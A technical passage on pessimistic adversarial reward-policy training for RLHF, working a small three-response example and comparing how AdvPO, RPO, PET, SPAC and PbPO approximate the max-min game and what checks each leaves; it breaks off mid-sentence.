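# Checking whether adversarial reward–policy training reached its pessimistic solution

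## The reward–policy game and the solution it is meant to reach

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Researchers call the language model the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

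Most of this work turns choices into rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. A reward function's preference likelihood is the probability it gives to all the recorded choices together, and the proxy reward is the reward function with the highest likelihood. The formula uses only differences between rewards. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the reward of any single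 response cannot be determined from comparisons.

The usual training objective is the average proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of a reference model (usually the same model before preference training). The penalty is there because the proxy reward is wrong in places, and a policy trained to maximize it tends to exploit those errors. This leads to overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sign of overoptimization as a growing gap between the proxy's scores and those of a stronger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement.

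### Three responses and 104 comparisons

A very small case shows where the trouble comes from. One prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. Annotators compared A with B 100 times and preferred A 70 times. They compared C with B only four times and preferred C three times. Nobody compared A with C. Since only differences count, B's reward can sit at 0, and the likelihood is then highest where the predicted win rates equal the observed ones:

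$$r_A = \ln\frac{70}{30} \approx 0.85, \qquad r_C = \ln\frac{3}{1} \approx 1.10.$$

A policy that simply maximizes the proxy reward always answers C, even though the evidence for C is only four comparisons. A response exactly as good as B would win at least three out of four comparisons about 31% of the time, but it would win 70 or more out of 100 only about once in 25,000 tries.

This problem also arises in bandits, where a learner picks among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that picking the arm with the best observed average works badly when some arms have few samples. It and the earlier *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) instead subtract from each arm's average a penalty that shrinks as that arm's samples accumulate, then pick the arm with the highest resulting lower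 bound.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, show why underestimates do less damage than overestimates. Their bound on the loss from optimizing an estimate has two parts. The first is small if at least one good option is not badly undervalued. The second is the largest overestimate among all options, so a single inflated score can lead to a bad choice. A language model's options are all possible texts, and annotators have seen almost none of them.

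More data does not always help, either. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward at any sample size above one. On the same problem, their pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

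### The game in its two forms

Pessimism means judging a policy by the lowest value it could have under reward functions that the data do not rule out. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let the likelihood decide what the data rule out. Write $\ell(r)$ for the log-likelihood of a reward function and $\hat r$ for the proxy reward. The plausible set contains every reward function in the model class $\mathcal{R}$ whose log-likelihood is at most $\zeta$ below the best:

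$$\mathcal{R}_\zeta = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R} : \ell(\hat r) - \ell(r) \le \zeta \,\}.$$

The quantity $\ell(\hat r) - \ell(r)$ is the likelihood drop, and $\zeta$ is the set's radius. With $V_r(\pi)$ for the average reward of policy $\pi$ under $r$, the pessimistic policy solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_\zeta} \big[\, V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{base}}) \,\big].$$

In this two-player game, one player changes the policy to raise the bracketed expression, and an adversary picks the plausible reward function that lowers it most. That function is called the adversarial reward.

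The game needs a fixed baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ because the data constrain only differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower the reward of every response by the same amount without reducing the likelihood, and the worst case would be uninformative. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons as the baseline. Under their theory, the learned policy then does at least as well as that distribution.

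Searching the plausible set for the worst reward is computationally hard in general, so Zhan and colleagues also give a penalized form, in which the adversary may choose any reward function but pays for a poor fit:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big[\, V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \lambda\, \ell(r) \,\big].$$

Here $-\ell(r)$ is the ordinary training loss of a reward model, summed over the comparisons, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the log-likelihood. A large $\lambda$ keeps the adversary close to the proxy reward, as a small radius would, while a small $\lambda$ lets it move farther from it.

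Published versions put the weight on different terms. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) weights the summed loss as above. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) averages the loss over the $N$ comparisons and puts a weight $\eta$ on the policy's value instead, so $\eta$ corresponds to $1/(\lambda N)$ and a larger $\eta$ means a stronger adversary. It also subtracts a KL penalty, which does not depend on the reward and so affects the choice of policy but not the adversary's best reply to any given policy.

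In the constrained form, the developer sets the radius, which is the allowed drop in likelihood. The penalized form replaces this limit with a penalty, and the drop that a given penalty produces isn't known in advance, so it must be measured after training. Too high a penalty leaves the adversary too constrained to change which policy is best, while too low a penalty leaves it so free that its worst case is uninformative about the true reward. Hahami and colleagues describe a similar effect for a group of reward models that disagree about a response. As the adversary's penalty for departing from the group's collective estimate rises, the effective reward goes from the group's minimum to its plain average.

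### Solving the example

For A, B and C the log-likelihood is

$$\ell = 70\ln\sigma(r_A) + 30\ln\sigma(-r_A) + 3\ln\sigma(r_C) + \ln\sigma(-r_C).$$

At the proxy reward, the log-likelihood terms sum to −61.09 for A and −2.25 for C. The adversary is allowed to lower the log-likelihood by 2. If the policy always answers A, the adversary uses the whole allowance on A and lowers $r_A$ to about 0.42, where the A terms sum to −63.09. If the policy always answers C, the worst case is $r_C \approx -1.0$, where the C terms sum to −4.25. At that reward the predicted chance of beating B is 0.269, and $3\ln 0.269 + \ln 0.731 \approx -4.25$.

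| Response | Record against B | Proxy reward | Lowest reward at a drop of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 wins in 100 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| B | baseline | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 wins in 4 | 1.10 | −1.0 |

The ranking has turned over. C has the best estimate and the worst lower bound.

A policy may also mix responses, and then the adversary has to divide one allowance between A and C. A quadratic approximation makes this easy to work out. Near its peak the log-likelihood falls by about $\tfrac12 I_A (r_A - 0.85)^2 + \tfrac12 I_C (r_C - 1.10)^2$, where each $I$ is the number of comparisons times the win rate times the loss rate. That gives $I_A = 100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 21$ and $I_C = 4 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. The plausible set is then an ellipse, the shape that Zhu and colleagues use for linear rewards. For a policy that answers A with probability $p$ and C otherwise, the worst case is

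$$0.85\,p + 1.10\,(1-p) - 2\sqrt{\frac{p^2}{21} + \frac{(1-p)^2}{0.75}},$$

where the factor 2 is $\sqrt{2\zeta}$ with $\zeta = 2$. Always answering A gives 0.41, always answering C gives −1.21, and the maximum, about 0.43, lies at $p \approx 0.95$. The exact likelihood gives nearly the same answer: 94% on A, 6% on C and a worst case of 0.44. B gets nothing, because moving weight to B only shrinks a worst case that is already positive.

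The policy keeps a few per cent on C as a hedge. If it only ever answered A, the adversary could use its whole allowance on A. Putting a little weight on C forces the adversary to split the allowance. At the exact solution, the adversarial reward gives A and C the same value, 0.44. If it gave C more, the policy would shift towards C, and if it gave C less, the policy would drop C.

The penalized form reaches the same solution with $\lambda \approx 0.103$. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the likelihood drop at the solution from 2 to about 0.54. Away from the solution, the two forms differ. If a policy answers C more than 31% of the time, each unit by which the adversary lowers $r_C$ gains it more than 0.31, while the three recorded wins for C add at most $3 \times 0.103 \approx 0.31$ to its penalty. The adversary can therefore always gain by lowering $r_C$ further, and the worst case is minus infinity.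 Zhan and colleagues and Liu and colleagues exclude this by assuming that all rewards lie in a fixed range. The rewards of a real model without such a limit can diverge in this way while the policy is still far from the solution.

### What the data must cover

If C's true reward is 1.10, the pessimistic 94/6 policy earns about 0.24 less than always answering C. If it is −1.0, which is also consistent with the data, always answering C earns about 1.85 less than always answering A.

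The theory makes this trade precise through coverage, meaning how well the compared responses represent the responses a policy would give. Zhan and colleagues measure it with a ratio. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e_r(y,y')$ be the error it makes about the reward difference between two responses. The coverage coefficient of a policy is

$$C(\pi) = \sup_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_{\text{base}}}\,[\,e_r(y,y')\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\,[\,e_r(y,y')^2\,]}},$$

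or zero if that is negative. It compares how wrong a reward function can be about the policy with how wrong it is on the recorded comparisons. In the example, if rewards may take any values, always answering A has a coefficient of $\sqrt{104/100} \approx 1.02$ and always answering C has $\sqrt{104/4} \approx 5.1$.

Zhan and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the true value of the pessimistic policy falls short of any target policy's by at most an amount proportional to $C(\pi)/\sqrt{N}$. For the same 104 comparisons, the guarantee against always answering C is therefore five times looser than the guarantee against always answering A. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism lets the learner compete with any single policy that the data cover well, no matter how poorly they cover the rest, whereas guarantees without pessimism need data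 that cover every policy the learner might choose.

Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for the penalized form, with the coefficient squared and an extra term for the KL divergence between the target policy and the reference model. Xu and colleagues need no KL term but restrict the policies to best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and a reward model picks one.

These theorems give rates, and their bounds are unlikely to be tight enough to certify a particular run. Both penalized bounds contain the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ bounds the size of the rewards, and this factor already exceeds 22,000 at $R = 5$. The guarantee is also relative to the policies the data cover, so if those are all mediocre, even a perfectly solved game may return a mediocre policy.

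The two conditions that matter most in practice are that the true reward belongs to the class $\mathcal{R}$ and that the policy solves the game. A training run provides little evidence about the true reward, since every quantity it produces comes from inside the class. But a developer can check whether the policy solved the game, because that is a fact about the two trained models. This check is needed because Xu and colleagues name the instability of adversarial training as the main difficulty of the approach.

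### Four claims in one sentence

A developer who reports that a run "reached its pessimistic solution" is making four claims:

1. The adversarial reward is still plausible: its likelihood drop is within the limit.
2. No plausible reward function makes the policy look much worse than the adversarial reward does.
3. No other policy does much better against the adversarial reward.
4. The checkpoint that the developer kept is the one for which all this holds.

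The penalized form has no $\zeta$, so whoever checks the solution must state how large a drop still counts as plausible. The worst case must then also include the penalty.

Each claim can be false even when the run looks healthy. Suppose the adversary gives C a reward of −3. The policy moves to A, which is nearly the right answer, but the likelihood drop is about 6.9, so the reward that caused the move is inconsistent with the data. On another prompt, the same adversary might move the policy away from a response that is well supported by evidence.

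Or suppose the adversary hardly moves, leaving A at 0.85 and lowering C to 0.90. The drop is a negligible 0.015, and the adversarial reward fits the data. The policy always answers C, which is its best response, meaning its best move against that fixed reward. But the adversary could have chosen a reward function with C at −1.0, under which this policy is worse than the baseline.

A policy that always answers B passes for a different reason. Its value relative to the baseline is 0 under every reward function, so no adversary can make it look worse. It has simply not learned anything, and against the adversarial reward of the solved game it could gain 0.44 by switching to A. (The duality gap adds up what the two players could still gain by best responses, and is zero at a solution.)

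The choice of checkpoint matters because the policy and the adversary can cycle. If the policy always answers A, the adversary's best response is to lower A to 0.42 and leave C at 1.10. The policy's best response is then to always answer C. The adversary lowers C to −1.0 and restores A to 0.85, the policy returns to A, and the cycle repeats. Half of the checkpoints in such a run answer only C. Practical training takes small steps instead of full best responses, which may or may not damp the cycle. The algorithm in *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds. The paper's convergence result is for that mixture, which is a different policy from the last iterate, the final checkpoint alone.

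A good benchmark score establishes none of the four. In the example, an always-A policy earns the same score whether it came from a nearly solved game, from the implausible reward of −3 for C, or from a run that happened to stop at the right moment. Xu and colleagues report a real case of this ambiguity, in which they trained policies to summarize online posts and counted how often a judge model preferred the result to a human-written summary. A policy trained on their adversarially adjusted reward, with no KL penalty, won 40.8% of the time. Policies trained on the ordinary proxy reward won 40.2% of the time with a KL penalty and only 7.2% without one. The policy clearly needs some constraint on that task, but we can't tell from a score of about 40% whether the constraint came from an adversary or a KL penalty.

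## How the published algorithms solve the game, and what each leaves to check

The game with three responses can be solved in a few lines of arithmetic, but when the players are a language model and a neural reward model, nobody can compute both players' best responses in general. Every published algorithm therefore simplifies the game. Some restrict one player's choices enough that its best response has a formula, and others improve both players in small steps. The simplification determines which of the four claims hold by construction and which still need checking.

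### AdvPO: an adversary confined to the last layer

A reward model is usually a language model with a different output layer. The network turns a prompt and a response into a vector $e(x,y)$, called an embedding, and a linear layer with weights $w$ turns that vector into a score, $r(x,y) = w^\top e(x,y)$. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, let the adversary change only $w$. Their method is called AdvPO. The adversary's weights must stay inside an ellipsoid around the fitted weights $\hat w$:

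$$(w-\hat w)^\top M\,(w-\hat w) \le b^2, \qquad M = cI + \sum e\,e^\top,$$

where the sum runs over every response in the comparison data and $c$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. The more the data vary in some direction, the less the adversary can change the weights in that direction.

Since the reward is linear in $w$, only the policy's average embedding matters. Let $g$ be that average minus the average embedding of a fixed set of reference responses. The policy's value relative to the references is then $g^\top w$, and the adversary has to minimize a linear function over an ellipsoid. Substituting $w = \hat w + M^{-1/2}u$ turns the ellipsoid into a ball, $\|u\| \le b$, and the value into $g^\top \hat w + (M^{-1/2}g)^\top u$. This is lowest when $u$ has length $b$ and points directly against $M^{-1/2}g$, which gives

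$$w_{\text{adv}} = \hat w - \frac{b\,M^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}}, \qquad \min_w\, g^\top w = g^\top \hat w - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}.$$

The worst case is the proxy value minus a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about the average difference between policy and references. The quadratic approximation for A, B and C has this form, with $b = 2$, diagonal entries of 21 and 0.75 in $M$, and B as the reference.

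Zhang and colleagues then train the policy on the reward $w_{\text{adv}}^\top e(x,y)$ with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The vector $g$ changes whenever the policy does, so the adversarial weights must be recomputed during training. Recomputing them takes little computation because $M^{-1}$ stays the same.

Earlier methods subtracted a separate uncertainty penalty from each response's reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO is less pessimistic than this, because the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. In the example, a policy that answers A 95% of the time and C otherwise is penalized 0.43 under AdvPO's formula and 0.53 under separate penalties. Hedging also has no benefit under separate penalties, because A's score is fixed at 0.41 and C's at −1.21, so the best policy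 always answers A.

The reference responses serve as the baseline policy, and a policy that matches them on average receives no penalty. Zhang and colleagues argue that this steers the policy well, but their argument assumes that the references have a positive true reward on average. Preference data cannot confirm this because they reveal only differences in reward. In their simulated experiments, the references are the chosen responses from the dataset, which pulls the policy towards good answers and may help even with a weak adversary.

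AdvPO solves its inner step exactly, but only over its own small set of reward functions, which differs from the plausible set in two ways. The first difference is in shape. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the curvature of the log-likelihood depends on the difference between the two embeddings in each pair, while $M$ is built from the embeddings individually. Suppose one coordinate of the embedding records the language of the response, and both responses in every pair are in the same language. The coordinate cancels out of every comparison, so the data contain no information about its weight. But each pair still increases the corresponding entry of $M$, so AdvPO treats the weight as well measured. If the policy then switches to another language, the adversary can barely lower the reward for the switch.

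The second difference is that the embeddings never change. Zhang and colleagues derive their uncertainty estimate for an infinitely wide network. Their bound includes a constant for errors outside the last layer, but they drop it because it is the same for all responses. If the network gives a bad response nearly the same embedding as a good one, no choice of $w$ can separate them. To find such errors, a developer needs an adversary that can change the whole network.

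Zhang and colleagues also choose the radius $b$, trying $b^2$ = 1, 5, 10 and 15 and keeping the value that stabilizes the uncertainty late in training while giving the highest reward on validation prompts. This is a sensible way to tune the method, but it doesn't establish what likelihood drop $b$ corresponds to, so the drop has to be measured by scoring the recorded comparisons with $w_{\text{adv}}$.

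PPO optimizes the policy only approximately, so the policy may still have a lot to gain against the current adversarial reward. An implementation also has to estimate $g$ from a batch of responses, and sampling noise makes the penalty too large on average. Zhang and colleagues also rescale the penalized reward to the size of the original one, because subtracting a penalty otherwise acts like a lower learning rate. Without a KL penalty, the rescaling changes only the size of the policy's steps. In their main experiments, which use a KL penalty, it also changes the balance between reward and KL, so training solves a slightly different game from the one in the formula.

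### RPO: the adversary disappears into the loss

Liu and colleagues take the penalized game and remove the adversary by algebra. With $L(r) = -\ell(r)/N$ for the average prediction loss, $\beta$ for the weight of the KL penalty and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, their game is

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \eta\big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{base}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + L(r).$$

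They first swap the order, so that the minimum over rewards is on the outside and the maximum over policies on the inside. For a fixed reward function, the inner problem has a well-known solution. Define

$$\pi_r(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_r(x)},$$

where $Z_r(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Then, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\log Z_r(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

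The last term is zero if $\pi = \pi_r$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the only best response and $\beta \log Z_r(x)$ is its value. What remains is a minimization over rewards:

$$\min_r \; \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x,y)\big] + L(r).$$

Solving the definition of $\pi_r$ for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z_r$. When this goes back into the formula, $\log Z_r$ cancels in the first term. It cancels in $L$ too, because both responses in a comparison share a prompt. After dropping a constant, Liu and colleagues are left with a loss for the policy alone:

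$$\min_\pi \; -\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log \pi(y|x)\big] + L\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right).$$

The first term is an imitation loss on responses from the baseline policy, for which Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses in the dataset. The second is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call the combination regularized preference optimization (RPO).

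The paper illustrates the effect of the imitation term with a dataset that contains one comparison, in which $a$ beats $b$, and no examples of a third response $c$. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ has probability zero, however the rest is divided between $a$ and $c$. A policy that splits its answers evenly between $a$ and $c$ therefore minimizes the loss, even if $c$ is the worst of the three. Adding the imitation term moves all the probability to $a$.

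#### When the swap is allowed

The maximum of a minimum is never larger than the minimum of the maximum, but the two can differ. Liu and colleagues prove them equal with a minimax theorem that Ky Fan published in 1953. Applied to this game, the theorem needs three things:

- The set of reward functions is compact, which in practice requires bounded rewards.
- The objective is "convex-like" in the reward: for any two reward functions and any weighted average of their objective values, some third reward function in the set does at least as well for the adversary against every policy. A convex set of reward functions is enough, because the value terms are linear in the reward and the prediction loss is convex.
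- The objective is concave in the policy over a convex set of policies. Liu and colleagues allow every distribution that puts no probability on responses the reference model would never give, and that set is convex.

Linear reward functions with bounded weights meet the conditions on the reward. The functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent usually don't form a convex set, because the average of two of them may not be a function that any network of that size can represent. A real language model can represent only some of the distributions the theorem assumes. Nobody knows how large an error this causes in practice.

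Without a KL penalty, equal values are not enough to recover the right policy. In the example without a penalty, the adversarial reward at the solution gives A and C the same value, 0.44, so every mixture of A and C is a best response to it. That includes always answering C, whose worst case is −1.0. Only the 94/6 mixture solves the original game. With a KL penalty, each reward function has exactly one best response, so the best response to the minimizing reward must be the pessimistic policy.

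#### What is left to inspect

RPO trains only one network, on a single loss, so training cannot cycle between two players. The adversary is still present implicitly, as the reward function $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A developer can compute this reward for the recorded comparisons and measure its likelihood drop.

The policy is by definition the exact best response to this implicit reward at every checkpoint, even before training, when the implicit reward is zero everywhere. Measuring how much the policy could still gain against this reward therefore always gives zero, whether or not training reached the pessimistic solution. A developer instead needs to check whether some other plausible reward function would make the policy look much worse, which requires freezing the policy and training a separate adversary against it.

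Liu and colleagues report that the probability of the chosen responses stays notably higher during training with RPO than with DPO, which they take as a sign that RPO reduces overoptimization. This is weak evidence that the game was solved, because the imitation term directly raises that probability whatever its weight.

The text of the paper gives the weight as $\eta$ = 0.005, but its list of training settings gives an "eta" of 0.01 for one series of models and 0.05 for the other, possibly a misprint for $\beta$. In further experiments on mathematics and coding, Liu and colleagues divide the imitation loss by the length of the response. By the same algebra, this corresponds to a different game, in which prompts with long chosen responses count for less. Since $\eta$ sets the strength of the adversary, anyone checking an RPO run should take the weight from the code.

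### PET: best-of-n as the policy's reply

Xu and colleagues also put the minimum over rewards on the outside, but without a KL penalty. Their method, pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET), makes the inner problem easy by allowing only best-of-$n$ policies. No rule for selecting among $n$ sampled responses can get a higher reward than picking the one with the highest reward. So within this class, the best reply to a reward function is best-of-$n$ with that same function, and finding it takes no training.

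PET starts from the proxy reward and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons from the dataset.
2. For each prompt, sample $n$ responses from a base model and keep the one that the current reward model scores highest. Sample one more response from a reference policy.
3. Compute the loss, which is the score of the kept response minus the score of the reference response, plus $\lambda$ times the prediction loss on the batch.
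4. Take a gradient step on the reward model, treating the kept responses as fixed.

The kept responses can be treated as fixed because each one already maximizes the score. A tiny change in the reward model can change which response scores highest only where two are nearly tied, and switching between those two barely changes the value.

Xu and colleagues train a one-billion-parameter model with $n$ = 64 and $\lambda$ = 10, making a single pass through the data at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-8}$. They report that the prediction loss ends up as low as the proxy reward's. A well-fitted pessimistic reward would give this result, but so would a reward model that had barely changed in training, so a good fit has to be considered together with a test of the adversary's strength. They define the prediction loss as a sum over comparisons, but their proof uses a bound for the average, which makes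 a difference of a factor of $N$ in the adversary's strength.

#### A reward can be solved while its policy is not

Minimizing over rewards gives the right adversarial reward but not always the right policy. If $n$ is large enough that A, B and C almost always appear among the samples, PET's objective with $\lambda \approx 0.103$ on the summed loss is lowest at $r_A = r_C = 0.44$, the same adversarial reward as in the solved game. Best-of-$n$ under this reward must break a tie between A and C. If it picks C, C's share of the answers is far above the 31% at which the penalized worst case becomes infinite, so the adversary could lower $r_C$ without limit.

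The correct mixture appears during training only as an average over steps. Near the solution, each gradient step pushes down whichever response is slightly ahead, so the kept response alternates between A and C. With small steps, the kept response is A about 94% of the time and C about 6%. The final reward model does not record these proportions.

The same problem affects PET's theorem. It states that best-of-$n$ under the learned reward does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the learned reward is the adversary's best response to the final policy, but minimizing over rewards does not guarantee this when the policy class contains no mixtures. Liu and colleagues' proof avoids the problem by using the KL penalty, which Xu and colleagues leave out because they consider it overly pessimistic.

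The theorem covers only best-of-$n$ policies, so it doesn't apply if the developer uses the learned reward to train a policy with PPO, as Xu and colleagues do in their main comparison. Best-of-64 can make a response at most 64 times as likely as it was under the base model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$. Xu and colleagues' PPO policy without a KL penalty ended at a divergence of 114 from the reference policy. PET never trained the reward model to lower the scores of responses from a policy that far from the reference. The PPO policy may still be good, but a developer would have to train a new adversary against it before calling it pessimistic.

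### SPAC and PbPO: two players taking turns

The remaining approach keeps both players and updates them in turn. It adapts actor–critic methods from reinforcement learning, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. In the adversarial version, the critic gives the actor's actions the lowest estimate that still fits the data reasonably well.

#### SPAC

The theoretical algorithm of Ji and colleagues, for self-play with adversarial critic (SPAC), goes through $T$ rounds. In each one the critic finds the exact minimizer $r_t$ of the penalized objective against the current policy. The policy then makes a partial move towards higher reward:

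$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\tau}.$$

The policy moves less when $\tau$ is large, and it never plays a full best response. Apart from statistical error, the bound on the loss of the mixture over all $T$ rounds shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

Ji and colleagues give three reasons why this version doesn't suit language models: it needs memory for a second model, the exponential reweighting cannot be computed exactly, and updating two models at different speeds can be unstable. They remove the critic with the same kind of substitution as RPO. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the update rule implies $r_t = \tau\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$, so training the next policy also trains the critic. The log-ratio compares the next policy with the previous round's policy, instead of with a fixed reference model as in RPO.

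The version Ji and colleagues ran departs from the theory in several ways. It used three rounds, each with about 20,000 prompts and one newly generated response per prompt. At $T$ = 3, the part of the bound that depends on the number of rounds is still 58% of its value at $T$ = 1. The theory also calls for a weight $\lambda$ that grows with the square root of the number of comparisons. They found this numerically unstable, so they used $\lambda$ = 1 and softened the adversarial term. The practical version minimizes $\log(1+e^u)$ instead of $u$, where $u$ is the critic's score for the policy's response minus its score for the dataset responses. The softened term flattens out as $u$ becomes negative, so lowering the policy's score further reduces the term less and less.

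Ji and colleagues conclude that the third round was close to convergence, because benchmark scores had nearly stopped rising and the loss was near zero. The flat scores are some evidence of convergence, but the near-zero loss is evidence against it. If a round left the policy unchanged, the implicit critic would be zero everywhere and both parts of the loss would equal $\ln 2$, for a total of about 1.39. For the loss to be near zero, the new policy must differ greatly from the old one and assign much lower probability to the old policy's own responses. A small loss shows that the optimizer minimized the loss well within the round, but it doesn't show that the two players had converged.

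Checking a SPAC run requires the checkpoints from consecutive rounds, because the critic exists only as their ratio. Ji and colleagues evaluate each round's policy separately, so the guarantee for the mixture does not apply directly to any score they report.

#### PbPO

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) applies the game to a setting where new comparisons keep arriving. In each episode of its method, PbPO, the current policy and a second policy chosen for exploration generate pairs of responses, and GPT-4 labels the better response in each pair. The baseline is the policy from the previous episode. In the theoretical version, the new policy is the exact solution of the constrained game on all comparisons collected so far, but the implementation uses the penalized form and alternates one gradient step for the policy with several for the reward model.

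When such a loop ends, neither the policy nor the reward model is necessarily near a best response to the other. The reward model may not have adjusted to the policy's latest update, or the policy may be optimizing a reward that would change with further training. PbPO is easier to check than most methods because its adversary is a linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the adversary's objective is convex for a fixed sample of policy responses. After training, a developer can freeze the policy and solve the adversary's problem almost exactly, as long as the size of the layer's weights is limited to keep the worst case finite.

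The adversary's strength also changes during training. Jia adds up the log-likelihood over a dataset that grows by 32 comparisons per episode, to 9,600 after 300 episodes. In the quadratic approximation, with the information matrix $I$ from the comparisons, the adversary's best response to a difference $g$ between policy and baseline has a likelihood drop of

$$\frac{g^\top I^{-1} g}{2\lambda^2}.$$

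If $\lambda$ stays fixed and the new comparisons resemble the old ones, $I$ grows in proportion to the number of comparisons and the drop shrinks accordingly. In the theory, by contrast, the radius grows slowly with the number of episodes. An adversary that was strong in the tenth episode may therefore have little effect by the three-hundredth, so one early measurement is not enough.

Jia's theorem bounds the total loss over all episodes, which implies that at least one episode produced a good policy. The theorem doesn't identify which episode, and it assumes exact solutions that the practical algorithm does not compute.

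### Retraining on new labels is a different thing

PbPO combines an adversary with fresh labels, but many other systems use fresh labels alone. They sample responses from the current policy, collect new preferences, refit the reward model and continue training. The reward model in these systems is trained only to predict the labels accurately, although the process can also look like a contest because policy training exposes errors in the reward model that the next round of labels corrects.

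Changing the policy while holding the labels fixed distinguishes an adversarial reward model from one trained only for accuracy. The adversary's best response changes because its objective includes the policy's value, while the other model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between AdvPO and an earlier method, adversarial preference optimization. As they describe it, the earlier method refines the reward model on high-quality preference data, but the policy still maximizes the plain estimate and can therefore exploit any remaining errors.

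New labels may well reduce overoptimization more than pessimism does, because they add information about the responses the policy actually gives. They also make it harder to tell what the adversary contributed. In one comparison, Jia simply refitted the reward model to the new labels before each round of policy training. Accuracy was clearly lower than with the full method, which suggests that the labels alone don't explain PbPO's results.

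The table sets out where each method leaves room for error. A test against a gold reward applies to all of them.

| Method | Exact | Approximate | Checks that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPO | Adversary's best response within the last-layer ellipsoid | Fit between ellipsoid and plausible set; policy training | Likelihood drop; an adversary that can change the whole network; policy's remaining gain |
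| RPO | Policy's best response to the implicit reward | Max–min swap for neural networks; minimization of the loss | Likelihood drop of the implicit reward; new adversary against the frozen policy |
| PET | Best-of-$n$ reply to the current reward | Reward training; choice between nearly tied responses; any later PPO policy | Likelihood drop; new adversary against the final policy; remaining gain of a PPO policy |
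| SPAC | Link between the implicit critic and the next policy | Critic's minimization; softened objective; small number of rounds | Likelihood drop from consecutive checkpoints; both players' remaining gains; cycling; choice of checkpoint |
| PbPO | Neither player's move | Both players' training | Likelihood drop over time; nearly exact adversary against the frozen policy; policy's remaining gain; cycling; choice of checkpoint |
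| Retraining on new labels | No adversarial game to solve | Reward model's accuracy on new responses | Prediction of held-out labels |

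## Checking that the adversarial reward still fits the preference data

A developer can measure the likelihood drop for every adversarial method in the table above. This check also takes the least work, because the adversarial reward only has to score comparisons that people have already labelled. If the drop is too large, the other checks provide little extra information.

### Measuring the drop

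For a recorded comparison $i$, let the margin $m_i(r)$ be the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. The comparison's log-loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m_i(r)})$. On a set $S$ of comparisons, the average drop is

$$\text{drop}_S(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\Big[\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m_i(r)}\big)-\ln\!\big(1+e^{-m_i(\hat r)}\big)\Big].$$

On the $N$ training comparisons, $N$ times this average is the likelihood drop defined earlier. At each saved checkpoint, the developer should:

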